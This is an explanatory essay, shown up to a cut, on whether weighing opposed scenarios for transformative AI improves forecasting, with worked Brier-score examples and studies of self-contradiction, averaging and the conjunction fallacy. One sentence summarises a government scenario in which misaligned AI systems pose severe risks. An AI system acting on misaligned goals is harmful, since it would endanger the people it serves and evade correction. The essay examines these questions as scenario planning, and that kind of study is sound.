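# Does holding deliberately opposed scenarios improve judgment about transformative AI?

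## What opposed scenarios are, and what better judgment would mean

Opposed scenarios are two or more accounts of the same period of the future, chosen because they conflict on the main uncertainty. Planning for several futures at once is familiar from national security. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that defence planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability. Governments and research groups now plan this way for artificial intelligence (AI), where informed people looking at the same evidence expect very different things.

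Two accounts from April 2025 show how different scenarios for transformative AI can be. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story in which AI systems automate AI research and then transform the world within years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did. A reader who takes both seriously can believe one, settle on a forecast between them, or keep both in mind as separate possibilities.

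Someone who believes only one of the two accounts has a clear plan, but no plan if that account is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that averaging the accounts, which sounds more prudent, is surprisingly hard. The accounts rest on different views of how technology changes society, so a mixture risks being an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Narayanan and Kapoor add that if their own account is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale. Their argument seems right about blending two stories but is much weaker against averaging two probabilities. Someone who would give an event a 20% chance on one account and 80% on the other can say 50% without believing in a halfway world. But 50% is not a plan, and a plan for a halfway world may suit neither of the worlds the accounts describe.

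Holding both accounts means working out what each implies while leaving the choice between them open. This takes longer and does not by itself produce a numerical estimate. Whether it improves judgment depends on what "improves" means, since judgment can improve in one sense but not in another.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which also gives more concrete definitions. One is AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Transformative AI need not match people at everything, which distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs most economically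 valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, usually without giving a probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains five. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows, adoption stays limited, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office describes the scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty, "not predictions", and says that assessing their likelihood is outside the scope of its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four classes of scenario from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first, progress stalls. The OECD judges all four plausible by 2030, but the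 report gives no probabilities for them.

Another way to build a scenario is to choose some uncertain features of the world and set each to a value. For example, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, describes combining three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. One study that the group reviews used 14 features, which combine in 15,116,544 ways. That is too many to think through, so somebody has to choose a handful, and opposed scenarios are chosen because they conflict. "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" are an opposed pair. The British set as a whole is less strictly opposed, since its makers expect the real future to contain elements of each scenario.

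A forecast is a probability or number attached to an event or quantity that someone can later check. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% probability that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. A forecast can also be conditional on a scenario. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2030 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

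People who set conflicting futures side by side are doing one or more of these things:

- contradicting their own estimate: assuming it is wrong, making a second one and averaging the two, which psychologists call dialectical bootstrapping
- imagining a future in detail, step by step
- scenario planning: trying out an organisation's plans in several futures
- arguing an assigned side, as a red team does when it has the job of attacking a forecast or making the opposing case
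- debating real opponents, sometimes as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would move them
- tying scenarios to forecasts, so that events can count for one scenario and against another

### Four things "better" can mean

Better judgment most obviously means accuracy, or forecasts that are closer to what happens. It can also mean better calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely will happen.

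Readiness, by contrast, means that an organisation has a workable response to more than one outcome, whatever it believes about their odds. The Government Office for Science wants officials to use its scenarios for this purpose, by asking how a policy would perform in each future and adapting it where it would fail. Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same use for AGI forecasts, and would ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

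The last meaning is understanding a disagreement, which requires finding its cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. Sarma and colleagues find three behind the dispute over AGI: whether larger versions of current methods will be enough, how fast capable AI will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level. Two people can agree that these are the cruxes and still disagree about every one. This is roughly what happened to the two camps from 2025. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they recount a two-day workshop where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. They left with a better understanding of how they differed about the long run, but they did not resolve that dispute.

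A practice can improve one of these and harm another. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will replace most clerical work in her country within five years. She spends a week writing a detailed scenario in which it does. She comes away with a new retraining plan, so she is better prepared. But the story now feels familiar, and her estimate has risen to 30%. If 10% was about right, the exercise made her forecast worse.

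Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement. If one expert says 10% and another says 90%, their average is 50%, the same as for two experts who both say 50%. That may well be the most accurate number available in both cases. But the first pair disagrees, so there is a crux to look for and perhaps two futures to prepare for, while the second pair is unsure. A minister who receives only the average cannot tell which pair she is dealing with. This problem affects AI forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts.

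### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy and calibration have the great advantage that researchers can measure them. The usual tool is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, here on the scale where 0 is best and 2 is worst. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used it to score the volunteers of the Good Judgment Project, their team in a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 90%, and therefore gives its failure to happen 10%. If the event happens, the score is

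(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if it does not,

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

One miss at 90% therefore adds as much to the total score as 81 hits. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Someone who believes 90% expects an average score of 0.18 by saying so, and a worse score of about 0.196 by exaggerating to 99%. For the official above, if events like hers happen 10% of the time, moving from 10% to 30% worsens her expected score from 0.18 to 0.26.

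An average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

To compute them, group together all forecasts that carry the same probability. Let N be the number of forecasts, f_k the probability in group k, n_k the number of forecasts in that group, o_k the share of them for which the event happened, and o the share over all forecasts. Then

- calibration = (2/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)²
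- resolution = (2/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)²
- variability = 2 o (1 − o)

Mellers and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 that puts these terms on the 0-to-2 scale for yes-or-no questions. Calibration in this formula measures error, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, so higher is better. Variability depends only on the questions. For example, rain is harder to predict in a city where it rains half the time than in a desert.

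Here are four invented forecasters who answer the same 20 questions. Ten of the events happen, so variability is 0.50 for everyone.

| Forecaster | Forecasts, and how many events happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all 20; 10 happened | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% on ten, 8 happened; 20% on ten, 2 happened | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cara | 100% on ten, 8 happened; 0% on ten, 2 happened | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
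| Dan | 90% on ten, 5 happened; 10% on ten, 5 happened | 0.32 | 0 | 0.82 |

Ann gives every event a 50% chance, and half of them happen, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Ben is just as well calibrated and can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cara can tell them apart as well as Ben can, but she is overconfident. Dan is confident but can't tell them apart at all.

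Suppose that taking an opposed scenario seriously pulls people's probabilities towards 50%. Dan's score improves a lot, from 0.82 to 0.50, if he moves all the way to 50%. Cara's score improves if she moves to 80% and 20%, but ends up worse than it started if she moves all the way to 50%, like Ann. Ben's score gets worse with any move. So a practice that makes people less sure can help overconfident forecasters and harm skilled ones. A study that reports only better calibration does not show whether anyone learned to tell one future from another.

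### Why AI is a hard case

All of this requires a decent number of events that either happen or don't, and transformative AI involves few. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but Convergence Analysis points out that for many questions about AI risk nobody knows which events are similar. Karnofsky compares transformative AI with two transitions in about 10,000 years, the agricultural and the industrial. Taken naively, that implies a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period. His own 2016 estimate, based largely on discussions of recent technical progress, was at least 10% within 20 years, which is at least 25 times as high. Counting past revolutions cannot settle which figure is the better starting point, and Karnofsky himself said the question has features he associates with near-impossible forecasting.

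Forecasters have a modest record on easier AI questions. Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That score uses a scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 2, it is about 0.41, compared with 0.50 for someone like Ann. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in 2026, forecasts of AGI's arrival had no track record because none had come due. They cite a review of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

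Many questions about transformative AI won't be answered for a long time, and some of the answers will be matters of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance at 80% and expected agreement in 2050 if it happened. Scoring that forecast could mean waiting decades for the panel to vote.

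A single outcome is also weak evidence of who was thinking well. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe, one question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Teams with forecasting training scored 1.44 on that question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower is better, although training and teamwork both improved accuracy over the tournament as a whole. If that had been the only question, the untrained people would have looked like the better forecasters. Transformative AI may well be the only question of its kind. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. A frightening scenario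 may prompt regulation that keeps it from coming true, and an exciting one may attract money that speeds it up.

Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that forecasters share. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, and so may err together. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of forecasts still leaves half of one person's error variance. Something like this may have happened in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured in hours of human work, an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in scored tournaments) and 3 among the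 public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Unless progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year, all three medians were too low, and averaging them would not have corrected the error.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a substitute for the missing outcomes. Organisers put highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgments. Feedback then takes days instead of decades. They call this a silver standard and want trust in it to depend on how well it agrees with real outcomes where those exist. It has the weakness just described, because two teams with the same blind spot would predict each other very well.

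So most of the evidence about forecasting accuracy comes from questions that close quickly. In Mellers and colleagues' tournament, questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Improved accuracy on questions about elections or border clashes is even weaker evidence of better judgment about AI in 2035.

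## Contradicting one's own estimate and averaging the results

A person can take an opposed view seriously by contradicting her own estimate, without writing a scenario or finding an opponent. Psychologists have mostly studied this with questions that already have answers, such as the date of a historical event, so unlike people who forecast AGI, they can check immediately whether second thoughts made anyone more accurate.

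### Listing reasons against a belief

This line of research began as an attempt to reduce overconfidence. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites typical results in which people were right about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure of an answer, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people rely on evidence for the answer they have picked and neglect evidence against it.

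To test this, they recruited 73 volunteers through a student newspaper in Oregon and gave them questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer answered ten questions in the ordinary way, by picking an answer and stating a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. On ten more questions, each volunteer first had to list reasons for and against both answers and rate the strength of each reason. These are the results for the 68 people who completed the task properly, with scores converted to the 0-to-2 scale:

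| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Resolution | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Brier score | 0.492 | 0.418 |

On the ordinary questions, the volunteers scored barely better than Ann, who answers 50% to every question. Listing reasons removed most of their overconfidence. They also got more questions right, and their probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones, but both improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

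Everyone had listed reasons on the later questions, so practice or extra effort might explain the result. Koriat and colleagues therefore asked 200 new volunteers to pick an answer and then write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason in favour barely changed overconfidence, which went from 9.8 points to 9.4, so effort alone was not enough. Writing a reason against cut overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2 and significantly improved calibration. Some volunteers also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 asked to give a contrary reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

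People who wrote one supporting and one contrary reason did not improve significantly, which weakens the case for comparing two opposed scenarios. Koriat and colleagues read these reasons and found that the contrary one often only qualified the supporting one. This group's calibration error did fall by 0.012, the same amount as among people who wrote only a contrary reason, so the contrast between the groups is weaker than it sounds. But another 44 volunteers, who wrote both reasons before choosing an answer, did not improve either. An opposing scenario may help just as little if its author writes it as a list of caveats to the one she favours.

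Asking people to consider the opposite seems to reduce bias more than asking them to be impartial. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found this both in experiments on how people judge new evidence about social issues and in experiments on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, and found that experts' estimates drifted less when they listed arguments against the number.

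The contrary view doesn't have to be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) had students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and then estimate the correlation between taking risks and succeeding at the job. Students who explained nothing put it at 0.32. Students who first explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters put it at 0.65. If they then also explained why risk-takers might make worse ones, their estimate was 0.33. If their second explanation was instead why risk-taking might make no difference, their estimate was 0.26, which was not statistically different from 0.33.

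But the alternative has to be plausible. In 1993 Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans detailed reports on the seven teams in one division and asked how likely the Montreal Expos were to win it. Fans who explained nothing put the Expos' chances at 46% on average, and fans who first explained how the Expos might win put them at 69%. Also explaining how the St. Louis Cardinals might win lowered the estimate to 45%, and explaining a Chicago Cubs win lowered it to 51%. Explaining a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well, lowered it only to 64%. An opposing scenario that its author finds absurd probably won't make her much less confident in the one she believes.

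Explaining a second outcome undid the harm that explaining the first had done, bringing the fans back to about 46%, the level of fans who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman did not test whether fans who explained two outcomes predicted the season better than fans who explained none. These studies therefore do not show that considering alternatives makes judgment better than it would have been with no explaining at all, although they are often taken to show that it improves judgment in general.

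### When looking for reasons backfires

Listing ten contrary reasons does not necessarily help more than listing a few, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows what it was. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and some read no ending. Some of those who knew an ending then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely the outcome would have seemed beforehand.

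Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a side a 48% chance of winning on average. Students who knew who had won gave the winner 58%. Listing two ways the war could have gone differently lowered this to 54%, which was not a significant change. Listing ten raised it to 68%, so the students who listed the most alternatives rated the actual outcome as most likely.

Sanna and colleagues think the students drew a conclusion from how hard the task felt. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, students typically rated listing ten thoughts a 6 and listing two a 3. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way for the Gurkhas to win may conclude that they never had much of a chance. That inference can be reasonable, since an outcome that was nearly inevitable would leave few alternatives to find. But here it misled the students, who became more confident in whichever side's victory they had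 read about.

The effect depends on how people explain the difficulty of thinking of alternatives. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people for either 4 or 12 thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Asking for 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed their difficulty on knowing too little about the subject.

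Koriat and colleagues' volunteers gave only about three reasons per question, which may be why they avoided this problem. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 would probably do well to write down her two or three best reasons for doubt and stop there. If she tries for more and gets stuck at six, her difficulty may show only that she doesn't know enough about, say, chip manufacturing. This advice extends a finding about hindsight to forecasting, since Sanna and colleagues asked only about past events.

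### Making a second estimate

Dialectical bootstrapping turns the contrary reasons into a number. Herzog and Hertwig, in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), proposed the method and gave instructions for it. After making a first estimate, a person should:

1. assume that it is wrong
2. think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could be mistaken
3. decide whether those reasons make the estimate too high or too low
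4. make a second estimate from this new point of view.

The final answer is the average of the two estimates. The second estimate should be wrong for different reasons than the first, but it does not have to be more accurate. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, averaging them cancels part of the error.

In an invented example, an economist estimates that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, but the true date turns out to be 2034, so her estimate is four years too early. The table shows how she would have done by averaging 2030 with various second estimates.

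| Second estimate | Its error | Average with 2030 | Error of the average | Do the two bracket 2034? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 years early | 2029 | 5 years | no |
| 2032 | 2 years early | 2031 | 3 years | no |
| 2040 | 6 years late | 2035 | 1 year | yes |
| 2048 | 14 years late | 2039 | 5 years | yes |

The estimates 2028 and 2040 are equally inaccurate, but averaging with 2028 leaves her less accurate than her first answer, while averaging with 2040 makes her almost exactly right. Bracketing the truth isn't always enough, since 2048 is so far out that averaging with it also makes her estimate worse.

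Herzog and Hertwig worked out that the average beats the first estimate if the second lies between the first and a point on the other side of the truth, three times as far from the truth as the first. For the economist, that means any year between 2030 and 2046. This range is wide, so a bold second estimate is often a reasonable gamble. But the range shrinks as the first estimate gets better. If she had started with 2033, any second estimate later than 2037 would have made the average worse than her first estimate. Since she doesn't know the true date, she can't tell how bold her second estimate can be before averaging stops helping.

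### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The benefit of averaging is easy to derive. Let T be the true value, and write the two estimates as

x₁ = T + b + e₁ and x₂ = T + b + e₂.

Here b is a bias that affects both estimates, such as a habit of expecting technology to arrive too soon. The terms e₁ and e₂ are random errors that average zero, each with variance s², and r is the correlation between them. The mean squared error of a single estimate is

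b² + s².

The error of the average is b + (e₁ + e₂)/2. The variance of its random part is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, so its mean squared error is

b² + s²(1 + r)/2.

Averaging halves the random part if the random errors are independent (r = 0), but doesn't reduce it if the second estimate repeats the errors of the first (r = 1). The bias term b² stays the same whatever r is.

Suppose a forecaster's dates are six years too early on average, and her random error has a standard deviation of four years. The typical error of a single estimate (the square root of the mean squared error) is then 7.2 years. Averaging two estimates whose random errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 7.1 years. If the random errors were independent, averaging would reduce it to 6.6 years, and if they cancelled perfectly, she would still be six years out.

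That is why guessing again does so little, and why Herzog and Hertwig want people to contradict their first estimate. If the second estimate has a different bias, the average has a bias of (b₁ + b₂)/2, which is close to zero when the two biases are similar in size and opposite in direction. An economist who usually expects technology to arrive too soon might guess too late a date once she assumes that she is wrong. But this is far from certain, because she draws her objections from the same reading, the same friends and the same sense of what is plausible.

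Averaging in another person's estimate reduces error more than averaging in a second estimate of one's own when different people's errors are less correlated. With n estimates, the random part of the mean squared error is s²(r + (1 − r)/n), where s² is its value for a single estimate and r is the correlation between errors. If the correlation is 0.8 between one person's errors and 0.5 between different people's, an unlimited number of estimates from one person leaves 80% of the random part, while two estimates from two people leave 75%. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) similarly found that when people guessed the number of objects in a container, averaging a large number of one person's guesses was hardly ever better than averaging two guesses from different people.

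### Does contradiction beat guessing again?

Herzog and Hertwig tried their method on 101 students at the University of Basel. The students estimated the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. They were off by about 130 years on a typical question. Then 50 of them went through the four steps with their first estimates in front of them, while the other 51 just estimated again. Herzog and Hertwig also calculated how accurate the students would have been if each had averaged their first estimates with those of a random fellow student.

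| Source of the second estimate | Reduction in error from averaging | How often the estimates bracketed the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same student, guessing again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same student, contradicting herself | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1% | 17.6% |

On these figures, contradicting one's own estimate improves accuracy a little over half as much as asking somebody else. Of the 50 students who contradicted themselves, 36 became more accurate and 12 less accurate. These students knew that only the better of their two estimates would count towards a prize, which encouraged them to be bold. To check whether this explained the result, Herzog and Hertwig offered the same deal to 50 more students who just guessed again, and the new group's accuracy improved by 0.7%.

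White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), reanalysed the data and concluded that the contradiction had added nothing. Students who just guessed again gave exactly the same answer 20.2% of the time, while students who contradicted themselves repeated their answer only 0.7% of the time. These repeats affected the results because Herzog and Hertwig measured each student's improvement as the median gain from averaging across 40 questions. A repeated answer gives a gain of exactly zero, and if zeros fall in the middle when the gains are put in order, the median is zero.

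For example, if averaging brings a student closer to the truth on 18 questions, takes her further away on 14 and makes no difference on 8, her median gain is zero even though she improves more often than she gets worse. Of the 51 students who just guessed again, 29 had a median gain of zero, compared with only 2 of the 50 who contradicted themselves.

White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. The error fell from 130.9 to 125.8 years for students who contradicted themselves and from 130.5 to 125.4 years for students who just guessed again, an improvement of 5.1 years in both groups. Of the five measures White and Antonakis tried, those that took a median of gains showed an advantage for contradiction, and those that compared median errors showed no significant difference.

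Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage depended on the measure, but saw no reason to prefer one that ignores unchanged answers. They argued that people really are reluctant to change their minds and that the method is meant to overcome that reluctance.

White and Antonakis seem to have the stronger argument. A forecaster wants smaller errors, and on this evidence she could have had them by guessing again. Changing an answer she would otherwise have kept is useful only if the change tends to help. But unchanged answers don't explain the whole difference. Excluding them, the students who just guessed again would have bracketed the truth roughly 10% of the time, which is still less than 13.6%. Contradiction probably made the students' errors more varied, but it is unclear whether it made their averages more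 accurate.

In a later experiment, reported in *Think Twice and Then* (2014), Herzog and Hertwig asked 285 students 20 questions with percentages as answers, such as what percentage of the world's people aged 15 or over can read and write. This time they used the mean error, which a cluster of unchanged answers cannot keep at zero. Averaging reduced the error by 1.9% for students who contradicted themselves, but not for those who just guessed again. Herzog and Hertwig estimated a 96% probability that contradiction had the advantage. The effect is therefore probably real, but about half the size they first reported.

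In the same experiment, one group had to think of reasons why they might be wrong before they wrote down any estimate. Their first estimates were off by 17.0 percentage points on average, while the other groups' were off by about 18.6. This reduction of more than 8% is over four times what students gained by contradicting themselves afterwards and averaging. The result also fits the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, where people listed their reasons before they chose an answer. Most of the benefit may come from looking for objections before there is an answer to defend.

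Finally, the students saw both of their estimates and gave a third. Few consistently chose something close to the simple average, and their final answers were slightly less accurate than that average would have been. People who make two estimates should probably just average them.

### Making the second estimate more different

Waiting is one way to make a second estimate less like the first. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people the same general-knowledge questions twice and found that averaging the two answers helped more after a longer delay. Herzog and Hertwig suggest that by then people had partly forgotten their first answers and the thinking behind them. According to Fiechter and Kornell (2021), Steegen and colleagues (2014) and van Dolder and van den Assem replicated the benefit of waiting.

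Another way is to answer from somebody else's point of view. Efendić and Van de Calseyde, in *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, suggest answering again as a friend with whom one often disagrees. In their experiments, published in 2022, averaging this answer with the person's own gave more accurate results than averaging with an ordinary second guess. Before the Swiss parliamentary election of 2007, Herzog and Hertwig had asked people to predict how the parties would do, first from their own perspective and then from that of a person unlike themselves. Averaging the two predictions helped about as much as it had with historical dates. A sceptic about AI could estimate the date that a particular researcher at an AI company would give. She may find this easier than attacking her own view, because she has probably heard the researcher's arguments and doesn't have to invent them.

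The third of Herzog and Hertwig's four steps, which asks people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may be a mistake. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) found in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* that people who had to answer this question before guessing again often decided they hadn't gone far enough, and made a more extreme guess in the same direction. That helps when the true answer is extreme but otherwise hurts. In the invented example, the economist who starts with 2030 might decide she was too cautious and move to 2028, which makes her average worse. Nobody knows yet whether the true date for transformative AI is extreme, so it may be safer to skip this step and ask for a different estimate.

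### Averaging probabilities

People often state their views about AI as probabilities instead of dates, and averaging probabilities works differently. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to AI replacing most clerical work by 2035, then contradicts herself and says 10%. One of these forecasts will get a Brier score of 0.02 and the other 1.62 (lower is better), so their average is 0.82 whatever happens. If she averages the probabilities instead and forecasts 50%, she scores 0.5.

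Averaging two probabilities that differ by d improves on the average of their scores by d²/2, which is 0.32 here, however the future turns out. But that improvement is over picking one of her two forecasts at random, and without averaging she would simply have said 90%. Averaging protected her from a terrible score but gave her no information about whether clerks will keep their jobs.

Bracketing can't help her with a single event either. The event happens or it doesn't, so the true value is 100% or 0%, and both of her probabilities lie on the same side of it. If they differ, one of them is always closer to the true value than their average is, whereas the average of two dates can be closer to the truth than either date.

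Over many similar events, a person's two probability estimates can fall on either side of the frequency with which the events happen. In the typical figure that Koriat and colleagues cite, people who say 90% are right 75% of the time. Someone like this who sticks to 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.42. If she contradicts herself by saying 10% and averages the two, she forecasts 50% and scores 0.5, which is worse. If her second estimate is 60%, her average is 75% and her expected score is 0.375, the best she can do if she can't tell which of the events are more likely.

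Even an overconfident person can take contradiction too far. Her second estimate should be what she would believe if some of her main reasons turned out to be weak, not simply the opposite of her first. Opposed scenarios make this mistake more likely because people choose them for being far apart. A reader who gives an event a 90% chance under the scenario she believes and a 10% chance under its rival should give the two estimates equal weight only if she thinks the scenarios are equally likely.

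Averaging is still a sensible default for someone who has two honest probabilities and doesn't know which is more accurate. Litvinova (2020) compared averaging a person's two confidence judgments with always keeping the higher one. Averaging consistently made the judgments more accurate. Keeping the higher one was risky, and did better only where people had at least a 60% chance of being right. Doctors often reach that level when making diagnoses, but we can't tell whether people forecasting transformative AI do, because they have no track record.

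### From historical dates to the future of AI

Of the tasks in these experiments, the election forecasts are the most like forecasting AI, but the resemblance is weak. Swiss parties had stood in many previous elections, and everyone learned the results soon afterwards. There are several reasons to expect smaller or less reliable gains on questions about transformative AI.

One difference between dating historical events and forecasting AI is that students have usable knowledge about history that they don't recall straight away. A student who dates an invention to 1750 may realise, on second thoughts, that it must have come after the steam engine. Forecasters have no facts about 2035 to recall, though they may think of an argument they had neglected, such as a shortage of electricity for data centres. It is harder to know how much weight to give an argument than a date.

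Shared bias is also probably a bigger part of the problem. When experts, superforecasters and the public all guess too low, as they seem to have done about software tasks in spring 2026, an expert who contradicts her first estimate may well guess too low again. Contradicting herself would have helped if it had led her to a higher number, but it could just as easily have led her to a lower one.

Waiting between estimates also works differently for AI, because the evidence can change a lot in a month, while the evidence about the date of a battle doesn't. If a new model comes out before a forecaster returns to a question, her second estimate will draw on information that her first one lacked, and averaging the two would pull her towards an outdated view. She should either make both estimates from the same evidence or use only the newer estimate.

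Dates can also be impossible to average. Someone who thinks that AGI will arrive in 2031, and then persuades herself that it may never arrive, has no second date to average with the first. She can instead estimate the probability of AGI by 2035, by 2050 and by 2100 under each view, and average the two probabilities for each year. But she then loses the benefit of bracketing, which produces much of the gain from averaging dates.

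Even if the gains carried over in full, they would be small. Cutting a ten-year error by 4.1% removes about five months, and cutting it by 1.9% removes a little over two. But the exercise takes only a few minutes, and a forecaster about to commit to 95% has more to gain from it than most. The best-supported version is to write down two or three serious objections before settling on a number. Asking someone who disagrees with her would improve her estimate more.

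People can also try this with a language model by asking it for a forecast, telling it to argue that the forecast is wrong and then forecast again, and averaging the two answers. The formula for averaging still applies, but both answers come from the same training, so a bias from that training will tend to affect both. Experiments on students can't show how large that bias is, or whether arguing the other side makes a model's errors more varied. A fair test would use questions whose answers became known only after the model's training ended, and would compare self-contradiction with simply asking the model again. Without that comparison, a gain from averaging any two answers could be mistaken for a gain from contradiction, as White and Antonakis argued had happened with the students.

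## Why imagining a future in detail makes it seem likelier

Someone can write down two or three objections in a few minutes, but a scenario takes much longer because its author has to imagine one future step by step and explain how each step leads to the next. The work can reveal possibilities she had missed, but it can also make that future seem likelier even when she has learned nothing new about it.

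### Details that make a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can only lower the chance that the story comes true. An earthquake that causes a flood can't be more probable than a flood, because whenever the first happens, so does the second. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The longer description fits Linda better, and people seem to judge the fit instead of the probability.

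Professional forecasters make the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. Some judged how likely an event was in 1983, and others judged the same event together with a possible cause. Students in Canada answered a similar question about a flood. These are the average answers (geometric means):

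| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake hits California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was over three times as likely as a diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the break would be if the invasion happened. That probability may be high, and it raises their estimate of the chance that both happen.

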